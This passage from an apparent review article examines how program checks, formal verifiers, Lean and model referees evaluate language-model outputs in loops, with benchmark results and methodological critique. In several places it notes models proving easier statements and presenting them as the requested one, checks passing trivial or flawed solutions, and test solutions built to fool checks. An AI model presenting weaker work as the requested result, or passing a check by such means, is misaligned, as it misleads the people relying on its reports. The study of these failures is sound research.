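| Leni without the recalculation loop | 359 | 89.75% |
| Leni with the loop | 365 | 91.25% |

The loop contributed only 1.5 of the 11.0 percentage points gained. The rest came from Leni's prompts and the other software around the model. The first row is also a weak baseline, because Dastidar took it from the benchmark's public leaderboard and did not rerun it.

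The loop's small contribution follows from its catch and fix rates, as in the revision formula. Without the loop, 41 tasks were wrong. The evaluator caught 20 per cent of the errors it examined, and Opus fixed 75 per cent of those, so the loop should correct 41 × 0.20 × 0.75, or about six tasks. This matches the log, in which the evaluator flagged eight workbooks, all wrong, and Opus repaired six. The evaluator confirmed another 389, of which 32 were wrong.

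The evaluator missed so many errors because LibreOffice does only a narrow part of the check. It calculates the value of each formula, but a language model still has to decide whether that value is what the task asked for. In the six rescued workbooks, recalculation exposed the problem, usually a formula that gave a different result from the one Opus had assumed. Dastidar expects that a program could make the comparison better than the small model does, but has not yet sorted the 32 missed errors by cause. Recalculation would not reveal any errors that came from Opus misreading the task. Dastidar estimates that a better evaluator could add up to 8 points, assuming that Opus could repair every error. At the observed fix rate, the gain would be about 6 points.

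Opus changed its workbook and entered a second round on 26 tasks, which doesn't fit with the study's other counts because the evaluator flagged only eight. The published counts may therefore leave out some workbooks that the loop fixed or made worse.

Dastidar also tried Opus in place of the small model to compare the recalculated values with the task, and the loop rescued two tasks instead of six. Dastidar attributes the difference to a model's tendency to rationalise cells it has just written. But each figure comes from a single internal run, and if the two evaluators were equally good, eight rescues would still split six to two or more unevenly about a quarter of the time. The small model also had special training, partly on explanations written by Opus 4.6. Leni has not tested a strong evaluator from another company without that training, which it would need to do to separate the effect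 of the training from that of using a different model.

For some tasks, Leni has no program to use as an evaluator. To catch invented premises, such as a financial method that doesn't exist, a second small model splits the question into claims and judges whether each is valid before Opus answers. With this step, Leni correctly rejected the premise of 97 out of 100 such questions, compared with 87 for Opus alone. In a separate test, it rejected none of 100 legitimate expert questions. The 10-point gain is much larger than the spreadsheet loop's, but it reflects the whole procedure, and a panel of language models decided which responses were correct.

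### Proving properties of safety-critical code

A test tries a program on particular inputs. Formal verification tools instead try to prove that a property holds in every case that a mathematical model of the program allows. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put three of these tools in a loop with Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote Java code to control a small ground robot, an underwater vehicle's safety system and a robot that searches for chemical leaks. Their software translated the Java into formal models for the three tools:

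- Dafny checks that each change of operating mode meets its contract, a statement of what must be true before and after.
- FDR4 searches the behaviour of the whole controller for deadlocks, where no event can move it forward, and for endless internal loops.
- Isabelle, a theorem prover, checks that every mode has an operation that applies to it and that certain conditions always stay true.

When a tool rejected the code, the harness turned the failure into an instruction for changing the Java, such as adding an exit from a mode where the controller could get stuck. Opus then edited its existing code.

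| Feedback to the model | Runs | Runs that passed all three tools |
|---|---|---|
| None, a single draft | 30 | 0 |
| Compiler and translation errors only | 15 | 0 |
| The same, plus failures from the three tools | 15 | 15 |

All 15 successful runs needed only two or three drafts. There were also ten single drafts for each system. Using the tools to pick the best of these ten would have failed on all three systems, because the drafts repeated the same faults. For example, all ten drafts for the ground robot contained a name that clashed with a reserved word, and none of the ten for the chemical detector compiled. Once such a fault was pointed out, the model could fix it in one edit.

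These faults would not necessarily make a robot behave dangerously, so the 30 failures are weak evidence that the first drafts were unsafe. The middle row is better evidence for the tools, because those 15 programs compiled and translated without errors but each still failed at least one tool's checks. The comparison slightly favours the full loop, though. The runs without the tools' feedback stopped as soon as the compiler and translator reported no errors, so they got one or two drafts instead of two or three.

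The three tools also missed the same errors less often than the panels of language models tend to. Only Dafny found a fault in six of the 15 programs from the middle row, and only Isabelle found one in two others. If the harness had lacked either tool, it would have reported some faulty programs as verified.

A formal tool can also reject harmless code. When the chemical detector finishes its work, it enters a final mode and does nothing. Opus first wrote this mode as an empty block, which Dafny and FDR4 accepted, but Isabelle could not complete its proof because no operation covered the mode. Opus had to add an idle step with no practical effect. A single round could take 10 to 15 minutes while Isabelle searched for a proof that didn't exist, compared with one to five minutes for all the checks in a run without an Isabelle failure.

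The opposite problem is more serious. An early version of the pipeline produced conditions that were trivially true. For example, it defined a valid state in Dafny as "true", so the tool could pass any program without proving anything about it. Wei and colleagues rewrote the templates that generate the conditions and added an audit for empty ones. They note that without these changes, the first draft would have immediately counted as a success.

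Even a meaningful proof about the translated model applies to the Java code only if the translation preserves the code's meaning, which Wei and colleagues have not proved. They also trace every requirement to some part of the program, but this catches missing features, not incorrect ones. They therefore offer the proofs as evidence for a human safety engineer to review, not as a certificate.

### Searching for proofs with a checker's error messages

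In mathematics, no translation step is needed if the model writes its proof directly in Lean, a language whose checker verifies every step. (Proofs in ordinary mathematical prose need a different kind of evaluator.) *VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model gains from Lean's detailed output compared with a bare pass or fail. It used two inexpensive models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, and 244 theorems from miniF2F, a collection of competition problems stated in Lean.

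The system first prompts the model for five complete proofs, and stops if Lean accepts one. Otherwise it keeps the steps before Lean's first error and records what remains to be proved. An ordinary program tries to replace the failed step with standard proof techniques. If that fails, the model receives the accepted steps, the remaining goal and the earlier failures with their error messages, and writes six different endings. Another model call estimates which partial proofs are worth continuing. The search runs for up to ten rounds.

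One of the theorems states that a whole number above 10 that is both a perfect square and a perfect cube must be at least 64. In all five of its proof attempts, Haiku assumed that the number was smaller than 64 and correctly showed that its square root had to be below 8. All five then failed on the next step, showing that the cube root had to be below 4. The search kept the accepted steps, which a pass-or-fail check would have discarded, and in the first round Haiku proved the missing bound by a different argument and completed the proof.

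Acharya and colleagues compared their search with three other methods, which they rebuilt with the same models. All four methods started from the same best-of-five results, and the costs below include that first stage for all 244 theorems.

| Method | Haiku 5.5: proved | Cost | GPT-6 Luna: proved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 136 | $0.40 | 118 | $0.58 |
| Best-of-five | 175 | $0.67 | 149 | $0.89 |
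| Then proof sketches, with no Lean feedback to the model | 177 | $2.54 | 153 | $3.58 |
| Then new proofs after written reflection on the errors | 205 | $3.15 | 186 | $3.74 |
| Then one step at a time, with Lean feedback | 209 | $2.99 | 193 | $4.36 |
| Then the search over partial proofs | 212 | $1.44 | 202 | $2.25 |

The search solved more than half of the theorems that best-of-five had left unsolved, and it cost less than the other three methods. With Haiku, its lead over the step-by-step method is small enough that it could be due to chance.

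The table has no best-of-*n* result at the same cost as the search. On each theorem that best-of-five left unsolved, the search cost about four times as much as five attempts did on average. A fair comparison would give those theorems roughly 20 more attempts, or fewer if hard theorems need longer proofs. Going from one attempt to five had already added 39 theorems with Haiku and 31 with Luna, so further attempts would probably have proved some more. The closest available comparison is the sketching method, which cost more than the search and added only two theorems with Haiku and four with Luna, but it requires the model to work differently.

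Letting the model read the error messages explains little of the gain. When Acharya and colleagues hid the failed attempts and Lean's messages from the model, the search lost only four theorems with Haiku and five with Luna, and the second loss could be chance. This reduced version still used Lean's output to keep accepted steps and repair failed ones. The full system completed ten of Haiku's 37 additional proofs and 17 of Luna's 53 by repairing proofs that best-of-five had rejected, before it called the model again. A checker that locates an error can therefore be useful even if the model never reads its message. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* similarly found that real error messages did no better than placebo feedback with small coding models.

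Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem is worth proving. Several miniF2F statements are false or trivial because they were mistranslated into Lean. A correct proof of a trivial statement counts as a success, and a false statement can use up the whole search budget. After the first five attempts, the system therefore asks the model how likely the search is to succeed, and gives doubtful theorems only two rounds. This and the ranking of partial proofs cut the cost of the search by 29 per cent with Haiku and 21 per cent with Luna, but the system proved one fewer theorem with Haiku and five fewer with Luna. The model also misjudged at least one statement, marking as false a theorem that the search proved.

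A program can also return a score instead of a verdict. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the better versions become the starting point for new ones. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) notes that scheduling rules found this way now run in Google's production systems, and that the scoring program has to exist before such a loop can start. Most tasks people give to agents come without one, and writing one by hand is slow and expensive.

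### Checks that agents write

The obvious solution is to have an agent write the check. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well 19 models do this. Each model received the instructions and environment for a task and had to write a program that would pass every valid solution and fail every invalid one. This is harder in one respect than doing the task, which requires only one valid solution.

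The 222 tasks involved calling software tools, changing records in simulated businesses and apps, and repairing code. Yin and colleagues ran the finished checks on 4,993 solutions the models had not seen. Valid solutions included alternatives to the reference solution, and invalid ones included near misses and deliberate attempts to fool the check. The table shows five of the models, including the best and worst on each measure.

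| Author of the check | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% |
| GPT-6-astra | 67.4% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 56.5% | 96.3% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% |

Every model's checks were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. GPT-6-astra's checks accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and 5.4% of invalid ones, so passing them multiplies the odds that a solution is valid by about 12. They look excellent as a filter, but in a loop they would send about a third of the valid solutions back for revision.

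False rejections are unevenly distributed across checks. Yin and colleagues examined nine models in detail and found that between 88 and 96 per cent of false rejections came from checks that rejected every solution to their task. In a separate set of GPT-6-astra's checks, about a third rejected every solution. Those shares suggest that the other checks rejected only a few per cent of valid solutions. A developer who used the average false rejection rate in the revision formula would therefore get a misleading forecast, because the loop would work well on most tasks but reject every draft on the rest until it reached the limit on rounds.

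The checks that rejected everything usually contained a requirement that the task did not. In one banking task, GPT-6-astra wrote a list of permitted tools but left out a harmless query for a customer's dispute history. All nine valid solutions made that query, so the check rejected them all. In a retail task, the check had to count three office items using a list of keywords. The list did not include headphones, so the check found only two items and rejected every valid solution.

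### Why an agent's own tests miss the fault

Agents could test their checks before submitting them, but the tests often relied on the same wrong assumptions as the checks. Yin and colleagues traced the faults in 16 of GPT-6-astra's checks. In eight cases, the agent had confirmed that a valid solution passed, but the solution it used happened to meet the check's unnecessary requirement. For example, two checks for a repair to the plotting library Matplotlib rejected changes in a folder that the task allowed, and the agent had tested them only with changes in other folders. More tests of that kind would not have exposed the fault, and neither would tests with invalid solutions, which should be rejected anyway.

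In the other eight cases, the agent never saw a valid solution pass the check, and said so in its final message. One reason was that the task environment allowed only 20 program runs, which the agent needed for both exploring the task and testing the check. With more reasoning, agents used up these runs more often. In the Pi harness, GPT-6-astra used all 20 runs on four of 127 tasks at low reasoning effort and on 77 at high effort, while its overall score barely changed.

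Yin and colleagues recommend tracing each condition in a check to something in the task, then testing the check on valid solutions that differ in a permitted detail. They also recommend saving some runs for the final version. They have not tested whether this advice helps. Because they chose the 16 checks to explain failures, the even split between the two causes may not be typical.

The harness around the model also matters. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, introduced Veritas, a harness for writing checks. It is unrelated to the theorem-proving system of the same name by Acharya and colleagues. Three of the harness's authors also worked on *VerifierBench*, so the two studies are not fully independent. The harness gives an ordinary coding agent three additions: a list of the evidence the check will receive, a library of rules from fields such as finance and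 law, and nine principles for writing checks.

In one task, an agent had to write a program that locates damage on a metal plate from ultrasonic signals. The environment included a placeholder program that always returned the centre of the plate. Without the additions, the agent's check required only a valid position on the plate, so the placeholder passed. With them, the agent simulated damage at three known points and required the program to locate each one, so the placeholder failed.

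In another task, a silver member booked a basic-economy flight and was entitled to one free bag. Claude Code's check allowed no free bags in basic economy, so it rejected the correct booking. With the three additions, Claude Code found a rule in the library that linked the allowance to membership, and its check accepted the booking.

Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with each benchmark's official check using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They counted a missing verdict as an error. With the same model, GLM-5.2, seven ordinary harnesses scored between 0.16 and 0.73 on simulated customer-service tasks, and Veritas scored 0.79. Veritas also came first on three other benchmarks, but its lead over the best ordinary harness was only 0.03 to 0.08, and two runs of Claude Code in the same configuration differed by as much as 0.08. The wide range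 among ordinary harnesses is therefore better supported than Veritas's first place.

Giving the agent more information made its checks worse when it had no guidance on how to use it. When Zhang and colleagues removed only the nine principles, agreement on the customer-service tasks fell from 0.79 to 0.25, compared with 0.56 for the same agent with no additions. The agent wrote more conditions and so rejected more correct solutions. Even with the principles, the checks were too strict for command-line tasks. They rejected an agent that did nothing in 97 per cent of these tasks, but accepted the official reference solution in only 45 per cent.

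### Official checks that accept too much

The checks that come with public benchmarks tend to have the opposite fault, which is accepting flawed solutions. Zhang and colleagues tested them with solutions they had separately judged correct or incorrect. In 33 of 146 customer-service tasks, the official check accepted at least one solution with a missing step or a slightly wrong value. On a benchmark of long programming tasks, they deleted one block of changes at a time from the reference solution. In 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these incomplete solutions still got full marks.

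Some checks had large gaps. One, for a data-processing task, compared five totals but not the individual records, so it gave full marks to a program that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". Another searched the text of a statistical analysis for certain patterns and passed a version whose survival times were random numbers. Yin and colleagues excluded 35 command-line tasks from their benchmark because the official software counted skipped tests as passes.

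The difference probably comes from whether the check's writer had a reference solution. People who write official checks usually have one, so they notice and fix a check that rejects it, but a missing requirement causes no visible problem. The agents in both studies had no reference solution and had to guess what a valid one would look like, and they often guessed too narrowly. As a simple safeguard, developers who have at least one correct example could run the check on it before starting the loop.

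In the revision formula, an agent-written check like this has a high catch rate and a high false rejection rate, while a lenient official check has lower rates of both. A strict check therefore does the most harm to a strong generator, and a weak generator gains little from a lenient one. Neither study ran its checks inside a loop, although Zhang and colleagues plan to.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) came closer to such a test in *AutoPyVerifier*. They started with model outputs already labelled right or wrong and asked a language model to write small sets of Python checks. Over 20 rounds, a model studied the outputs that the checks had wrongly accepted or rejected and revised the checks. This corrects both kinds of error, but it requires labelled examples, which the agents in the other two studies did not have.

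They then gave the best checks to GPT-4.1 as tools and told it to call at least one on a draft before giving its final answer.

| Task | Accuracy without checks | Accuracy with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 39.0% | 42.9% |
| Calling software functions (ComplexFuncBench) | 61.7% | 63.3% |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 34.7% | 51.7% |

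The largest gain was on precise instructions, where a short program can often check a requirement directly. But GPT-4.1 received extra computation along with the checks, and Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had refined the checks on answers to the same benchmarks. Revising the checks also didn't always help with another generator. GPT-5.4's revisions raised the accuracy score of its function-calling checks from 30.1 to 85.1 on GPT-4.1's outputs, but the original and revised checks both scored 49.7 on outputs from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

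## Mathematical proofs written by one agent and refereed by another

Lean can check a proof only after someone has translated the theorem and proof into Lean's language. Mathematicians write in ordinary prose, and agents often change the meaning when they translate it. In *Turing Agent*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an agent translate 143 statements from theoretical computer science into Lean. Nearly all the translations compiled, but only about 57 to 62 per cent kept the original meaning, depending on the model.

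Proofs in ordinary language are a good test of generator-evaluator pairs. A proof is right or wrong, unlike a web design, so experts can count the evaluator's mistakes. But no program can check these proofs, so the evaluator has to be a person or a language model, and there are far too few people to do the work. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an internal model, about half of them unverified. Within days, according to Liu, the company withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

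### The Olympiad pipeline of 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students with six problems, each requiring a complete proof. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) used only prompts to build a verification-and-refinement loop for these problems. The same model performs every role, without web search, code or other tools.

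1. The solver writes a solution. Its instructions put rigour above reaching the right final answer, and tell it to present a partial result if it can't find a complete proof.
2. The solver reviews its solution and tries to improve it.
3. The verifier checks the solution step by step and lists its faults in a "bug report".
4. The model reviews the bug report and deletes any fault that isn't real. This step is optional.
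5. The solver revises the solution, and the loop returns to step 3.
6. The harness accepts a solution that passes five checks in a row, and rejects one in which serious faults keep appearing.

The second step exists because Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models tested, could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per request, and it almost always used them all on the first draft. Asking it to continue gave it another 32,768.

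The verifier sorts faults into two kinds. A critical error breaks the logic of the proof. For example, a solver might infer from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D, which fails for 5 > 4 and 10 > 1. The verifier then stops checking everything that depends on the error, but still checks any independent parts, such as the other cases of a proof by cases. A justification gap is a step whose conclusion may be true but whose argument is incomplete. The verifier notes the gap, assumes the conclusion and continues checking, so a single report can cover faults throughout the proof. The verifier must not repair any fault it finds.

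Step 4 reduces false rejections, while the five checks reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections. If the verifier passes a correct proof 90 per cent of the time, and its verdicts are independent, only 59 per cent of correct proofs will pass five times in a row. False rejections do less harm here than they would in a filter, because a rejected proof goes back to the solver, which may only need to explain a step more fully. Huang and Yang encourage the solver to do this even when it disagrees with the criticism.

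With each of three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5), the pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. MathArena, an independent evaluation project, had tested the same models by having each one generate 32 solutions to every problem and pick one for human graders. With this best-of-32 method, Gemini scored 31.6 per cent, Grok-4 21.4 and GPT-5 38.1.

MathArena also ran the pipeline with Gemini on a 2025 competition for university students, held after Huang and Yang had published their code. The pipeline scored 94.5 per cent, which would have placed it third among 434 human contestants. Gemini alone scored 57.7 per cent, which would have placed it 92nd.

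These gains are large, but it isn't clear how much of them came from the evaluator. Huang and Yang ran the procedure several times on a problem, with many rounds in each run, and did not match the total computation to that of the 32 attempts. The pipeline also lets the model reason about one solution for far longer than a single request does. Huang and Yang saw a noticeable improvement after step 2, before the verifier ran. A fairer test would give the solver the same total number of tokens to keep improving its own work without bug reports.

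They also didn't measure the verifier's error rates. From long use, they report that it seldom missed a critical error, and that when it reported one, the proof almost always needed some revision, even if the error wasn't critical. The justification gaps it reported were less reliable, since some were steps that a mathematician would consider obvious.

### Aletheia: a verifier that can send a proof back to the start

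By early 2026, similar loops were working on research problems. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent with a generator, a verifier and a reviser. Aletheia is built on Gemini Deep Think, a version of Gemini that explores several lines of reasoning at once.

A diagram from Google DeepMind (2026) shows three possible outcomes after the verifier checks a solution. A correct solution becomes the final output, and one that needs minor fixes goes to the reviser. A critically flawed solution goes back to the generator for a new attempt, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*. Restarting matters because a loop that can only revise may spend all its rounds patching an argument that cannot work. Aletheia stops when the verifier approves a solution or after a preset number of attempts.

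Feng and colleagues separated the verifier because they noticed the model could recognise flaws in a finished solution that it had overlooked while writing it. They offer two possible explanations. Training may reward a model for guessing or bluffing when it has to produce an answer. Or a long chain of reasoning may mislead a model that has it in context, making a wrong solution look more probable. Only the second explanation gives a reason to hide the reasoning from the verifier.

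Feng and colleagues also tested Deep Think alone with increasing amounts of computation, which makes their comparison better than Huang and Yang's. Human experts graded solutions to 30 Olympiad-level problems, and Aletheia scored 93 per cent without tools. Deep Think scored lower at every amount of computation tested, including larger amounts than Aletheia used. Feng and colleagues could not control Aletheia's computation exactly, but the result is still good evidence that the loop's benefit does not come only from extra computation.

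The verifier also lets Aletheia return no answer. Aletheia answered 29 of the 30 Olympiad problems and scored 96 per cent on those. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60 per cent, and more than 82 per cent of its answers were right. It therefore solved about half the exercises, but a mathematician using it would have had few wrong proofs to read. Feng and colleagues suspect that many researchers would accept this trade, because experts have little time to check proofs.

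### Seven hundred open problems

The same verifier looked much worse on harder problems. In December 2025, the team ran Aletheia on all 700 problems then marked "open" in a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports what human mathematicians found when they checked the results.

| Result | Problems |
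|---|---|
| No solution passed the verifier | 488 |
| A solution passed but was fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| A solution passed and was technically right, but answered a question Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| A solution passed and answered the intended question | 13 |
| A solution passed but the graders could not classify it | 12 |

The mathematicians found flaws in 68.5 per cent of the 200 accepted solutions they could grade. Accepted solutions to the Olympiad problems, by contrast, scored 96 per cent.

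The share of accepted solutions that are right can fall sharply on open problems even if the verifier is almost as accurate as before. In the filtering formula, a check multiplies the odds that a solution is right, and on open problems those odds start very low. Suppose a verifier passes 95 per cent of right solutions and 10 per cent of wrong ones. If half the solutions are right, about 90 per cent of those it passes will be right. If one in 20 is right, only a third will be. Aletheia's results fit this pattern. Leaving out the 12 unclassified cases, it failed to produce a technically right solution to 625 problems, and its verifier accepted a flawed solution to 137 of these, or 22 per cent. That figure covers the whole loop, in which a wrong solution may have had several chances to pass.

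The 50 solutions to unintended questions are a different kind of failure. Aletheia did not receive the database's list of conventions, so it often chose the wrong one of two valid meanings of a technical term. In other cases, the problem had been copied wrongly or Erdős had misstated it. A verifier that receives the same problem statement as the generator cannot tell what the author meant, and neither can Lean.

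Even among the 13 intended answers, eight were already in the literature. The mathematicians spent longer finding this out than checking whether the proofs were correct.

Cited theorems are another weak point. After Google DeepMind trained the model to search the web, it rarely invented papers but still misquoted real ones. In one solution, it attributed a "classical result" on prime factors to a 1976 paper by Galambos that does not contain it. InfoQ (2026) quotes the researchers' judgment that Aletheia, even with its verifier, is "still more prone to errors than human experts."

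### Rethlas: a continuous author and a fresh referee

In Rethlas, the theorem-proving system that Liu helped develop, one agent writes the proofs and keeps its context between rounds, while a new referee agent reviews each submission. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains how each agent uses its context.

The author agent works much as a mathematician would: it tries small examples, looks for counterexamples, searches a database of millions of published theorems and proposes ways to split the problem into parts. It records all of this in a working memory. If it can't carry out any of its plans, it gives each one to a subagent, along with the difficulties that arose under the other plans. If the subagents fail too, it looks for their common obstacle and makes new plans.

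The referee has none of the history behind the proof. It reads the proof in order, looking for skipped steps and errors. If the proof never uses one of the theorem's assumptions, the referee considers whether the assumption is unnecessary or part of the argument is missing. It also looks up every cited theorem to check that it exists, that it applies, and that its source defines terms the same way the proof does.

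Liu compares Rethlas with similar models used through their ordinary web interfaces at the strongest setting.

| Problem | Model alone | With Rethlas |
|---|---|---|
| A question about algebraic groups | GPT-5.5 Pro: wrong proof | GPT-5.5: correct proof in 44 minutes |
| A conjecture about polynomials associated with matroids (structures that generalise linear independence) | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra: incomplete | GPT-5.6 Sol: counterexample in just under 5 hours |
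| The Manin constant conjecture in number theory | GPT-6 Astra: needed many rounds of human guidance | GPT-6 Astra, with a stricter referee: correct proof without guidance |

The table shows that Rethlas can solve problems on which a strong chatbot fails, but not how often. The developers selected these cases, and Liu warns that the notes reflect a personal perspective. The comparisons don't match running time or cost, and the proof-writing agent's search tools, memory and subagents may have contributed more than the referee did. Liu also reports a problem that Rethlas failed to solve in all three runs. The referee rejected every draft in those runs, so the system did not present a wrong proof as finished.

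Two of the successes contain faults that the referee missed. The proof about algebraic groups relied on a theorem from a copyrighted book. To make citations easier to check, Rethlas requires its author to quote every cited theorem in full, which in this case would have meant reproducing copyrighted text. The author so cited a survey of the book instead, but the survey omits the part of the theorem that the proof needed.

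The other success was a solution to an open problem in commutative algebra, posed by D. D. Anderson in 2014. A second system, Archon, translated this proof into Lean and completed it there, so the result is certain. But Archon had to fill non-trivial gaps, some of them in the proof itself. The referee is supposed to accept a proof only when it finds no gaps, so its standard was evidently lower than Lean's. Many arguments that human referees accept would probably need the same kind of work.

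Liu also sees limits in the loop. The author agent follows one main line of argument at a time, and it has to reread the whole draft each round, including parts the referee has already approved. Liu and colleagues built two larger systems, Danus and Pharos, to get around these limits by dividing a proof among many agents.

### A referee with no known false acceptances

An, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested the referee in *QED* on research problems and found no false acceptances. Seven experts or groups of experts contributed 18 projects whose solutions they did not know. The referee, which used GPT-5.5, judged 214 candidate proofs and accepted 17. The experts agreed that all 17 were correct.

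QED divides the referee's work into stages. A first agent compares the theorem in the proof with the original problem word by word, because models sometimes prove an easier statement and present it as the one requested. It also checks the citations and the overall structure of the argument. Proofs that pass go to a second agent, which checks every step. An and colleagues introduced this division after finding that a single agent doing all of this missed important faults.

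The author's instructions also make the referee's job easier. The author has to mark every difficult original step and write it out in full, without words such as "clearly" or "obviously". Without this rule, the author tended to explain the easy parts at length and sketch the hard ones. On two probability problems that each required a lower and an upper bound, it developed the easier lower bound and only outlined the upper bound.

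In early versions of QED, the same model wrote and judged the proofs in separate calls, and it often missed subtle flaws in its own work. An and colleagues attribute this to self-preference and call the later referee more independent. But GPT-5.5 both wrote and judged all 214 candidates in the successful test, so the improvement must have come from something other than a change of model family, such as the narrower tasks, the stricter format or a better model.

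Seventeen acceptances are also too few to show that the referee is nearly infallible. If the cases were independent, the true error rate among accepted proofs could still be as high as about 16 per cent. They probably weren't independent, because QED solved only five of the 18 projects and many of the accepted proofs may concern the same few problems. Nobody measured how many of the 197 refused proofs were correct, and a referee can avoid false acceptances by refusing almost everything.

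An and colleagues compared QED with the model alone on two of the problems QED had solved. GPT-5.5 Pro failed in all ten attempts, five on each problem. QED's runs cost about $1,000 and $200, so the comparison was not at equal cost. QED's simpler mode, a loop of writing and checking, also failed on both problems because the proof-writing agent kept changing strategy. The successful mode began by choosing a plan. After a failed check, a separate agent decided whether to repair the proof, change the plan or start again.

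### Proposing errors and then checking them

A strict referee is useful only if it also accepts most correct proofs. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* therefore measures success as the share of wrong proofs that a referee rejects while rejecting at most a fixed share of correct ones, usually 5 per cent. The two rates need different treatment because correct proofs of hard problems are rare. Rejecting one may mean losing a discovery, whereas accepting a wrong one takes up some of an expert's time.

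The cost in expert time follows from the filtering formula. With *p*, *A* and *B* defined as before, the number of proofs an expert must read for each right one is the reciprocal of precision:

1 + (1 − *p*)*A* / (*pB*)

Suppose one proof in 100 is correct and the referee passes 95 per cent of the correct ones. If it rejects 38 per cent of the wrong ones, an expert who reads every proof it passes will read about 65 for each correct one. If it rejects 70 per cent, the expert will read about 32, and at 90 per cent about 11.

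The paper's referee, OSVerify, divides the work between two agents. The first, the proposer, looks for possible errors. It examines the whole proof, then each of two parts, then smaller parts of those, making up to seven passes with the usual settings. It always has the complete proof in its context, because a step read in isolation can seem wrong when an earlier line justifies it. The proposer is meant to find at least one real error in every wrong proof, even if it also raises many false alarms.

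The second agent, the validator, receives the problem, the proof and a single proposed error. It judges each error 16 times, calling it unreal, minor or substantial. The proof's score is the highest share of "substantial" verdicts that any of its proposed errors receives. Suppose the proposer suggests three errors, and the validator calls them substantial 1, 3 and 13 times out of 16. The proof then scores 13/16, or 0.81. The two weaker errors do not add to this score, and the harness rejects the proof if the score is above the threshold.

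This design assumes that confirming a particular error is easier than finding one. The researchers tested this with one model, gpt-oss-120b, on a set of research-level proofs. On a standard measure of how well a judge separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.68 when it judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged one proposed error at a time.

They then compared OSVerify with two other methods. In the first, the model judges the whole proof once. In the second, voting, the model judges the whole proof 16 times, and the harness rejects the proof if the share of negative judgments reaches a threshold. The table gives the percentage of wrong proofs each method rejected while rejecting at most 5 per cent of correct ones.

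| Method, with gpt-oss-120b | Putnam100 (university competition) | Hard2Verify (competition problems) | FirstProof-Eval (research problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judgment | 0 | 54.4 | 0 |
| Voting, 16 judgments | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
| OSVerify | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| OSVerify with a specially trained validator | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |

A zero means that the judge rejected more than 5 per cent of correct proofs, so the only way to stay within the limit was to accept every proof. The judge may still have caught some incorrect proofs.

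Training the validator helped on two of the sets but not on Hard2Verify, where the untrained validator already confirmed nearly all the real errors it received. The validator can reject a proof only for errors that the proposer submits, so only a better proposer could have improved the score.

The test sets are small. Hard2Verify has 37 correct proofs and FirstProof-Eval has 35, so the 5 per cent limit allows only one false rejection on each. The researchers also chose the thresholds on the same proofs they used to measure the results. This inflates the figures for both voting and OSVerify, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than either figure alone.

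OSVerify used more model calls than 16 votes, but this doesn't explain its lead. At an equal token budget on Putnam100, it rejected more than twice as many wrong proofs as voting, and the trained version rejected 94.8 per cent of them. A larger budget helps voting little, because extra votes only give a more precise estimate of how often the model rejects a proof.

The researchers also tested a rule that rejects a proof if any of 16 judgments is negative, a stricter version of Huang and Yang's requirement of five passes in a row. On Putnam100 and FirstProof-Eval, this rule rejected more than 10 per cent of correct proofs with both models they tried.

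OSVerify's advantage over voting varied with the model and the task. With GPT-5 mini, it was 25 points on Putnam100 but less than 3 on Hard2Verify. The researchers used weak models to simulate problems too hard for the referee to solve, so these tests don't show how large the advantage would be with the strongest models.

The validator can also be added to other referees. One existing method rewrites a proof as self-contained blocks and checks each block. With ordinary voting, it rejected 89.6 per cent of the wrong proofs in Hard2Verify, compared with 84.7 per cent for OSVerify. When that method proposed errors and the validator checked them, the figure rose to 94.4 per cent. Separating proposing from validating therefore seems more important than how OSVerify divides up a proof.

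### Errors that other reviews had missed

Using OSVerify with stronger models, the researchers reviewed 11 OpenAI preprints, each presenting a solution to a central problem in its area. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in every preprint. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal models had missed. The mistakes were in the written arguments and statements, and the main conclusions still held after corrections.

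Liu describes two cases in which other models had already reviewed the work. In the first, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture from 2022, and Codex reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong in three more reviews. OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the argument.

The second case was the Manin constant conjecture, which had been open for more than 50 years. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra reviewed an early draft of the proof in 12 separate rounds without finding an error. OSVerify, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, found one and suggested corrections for the three places it affected.

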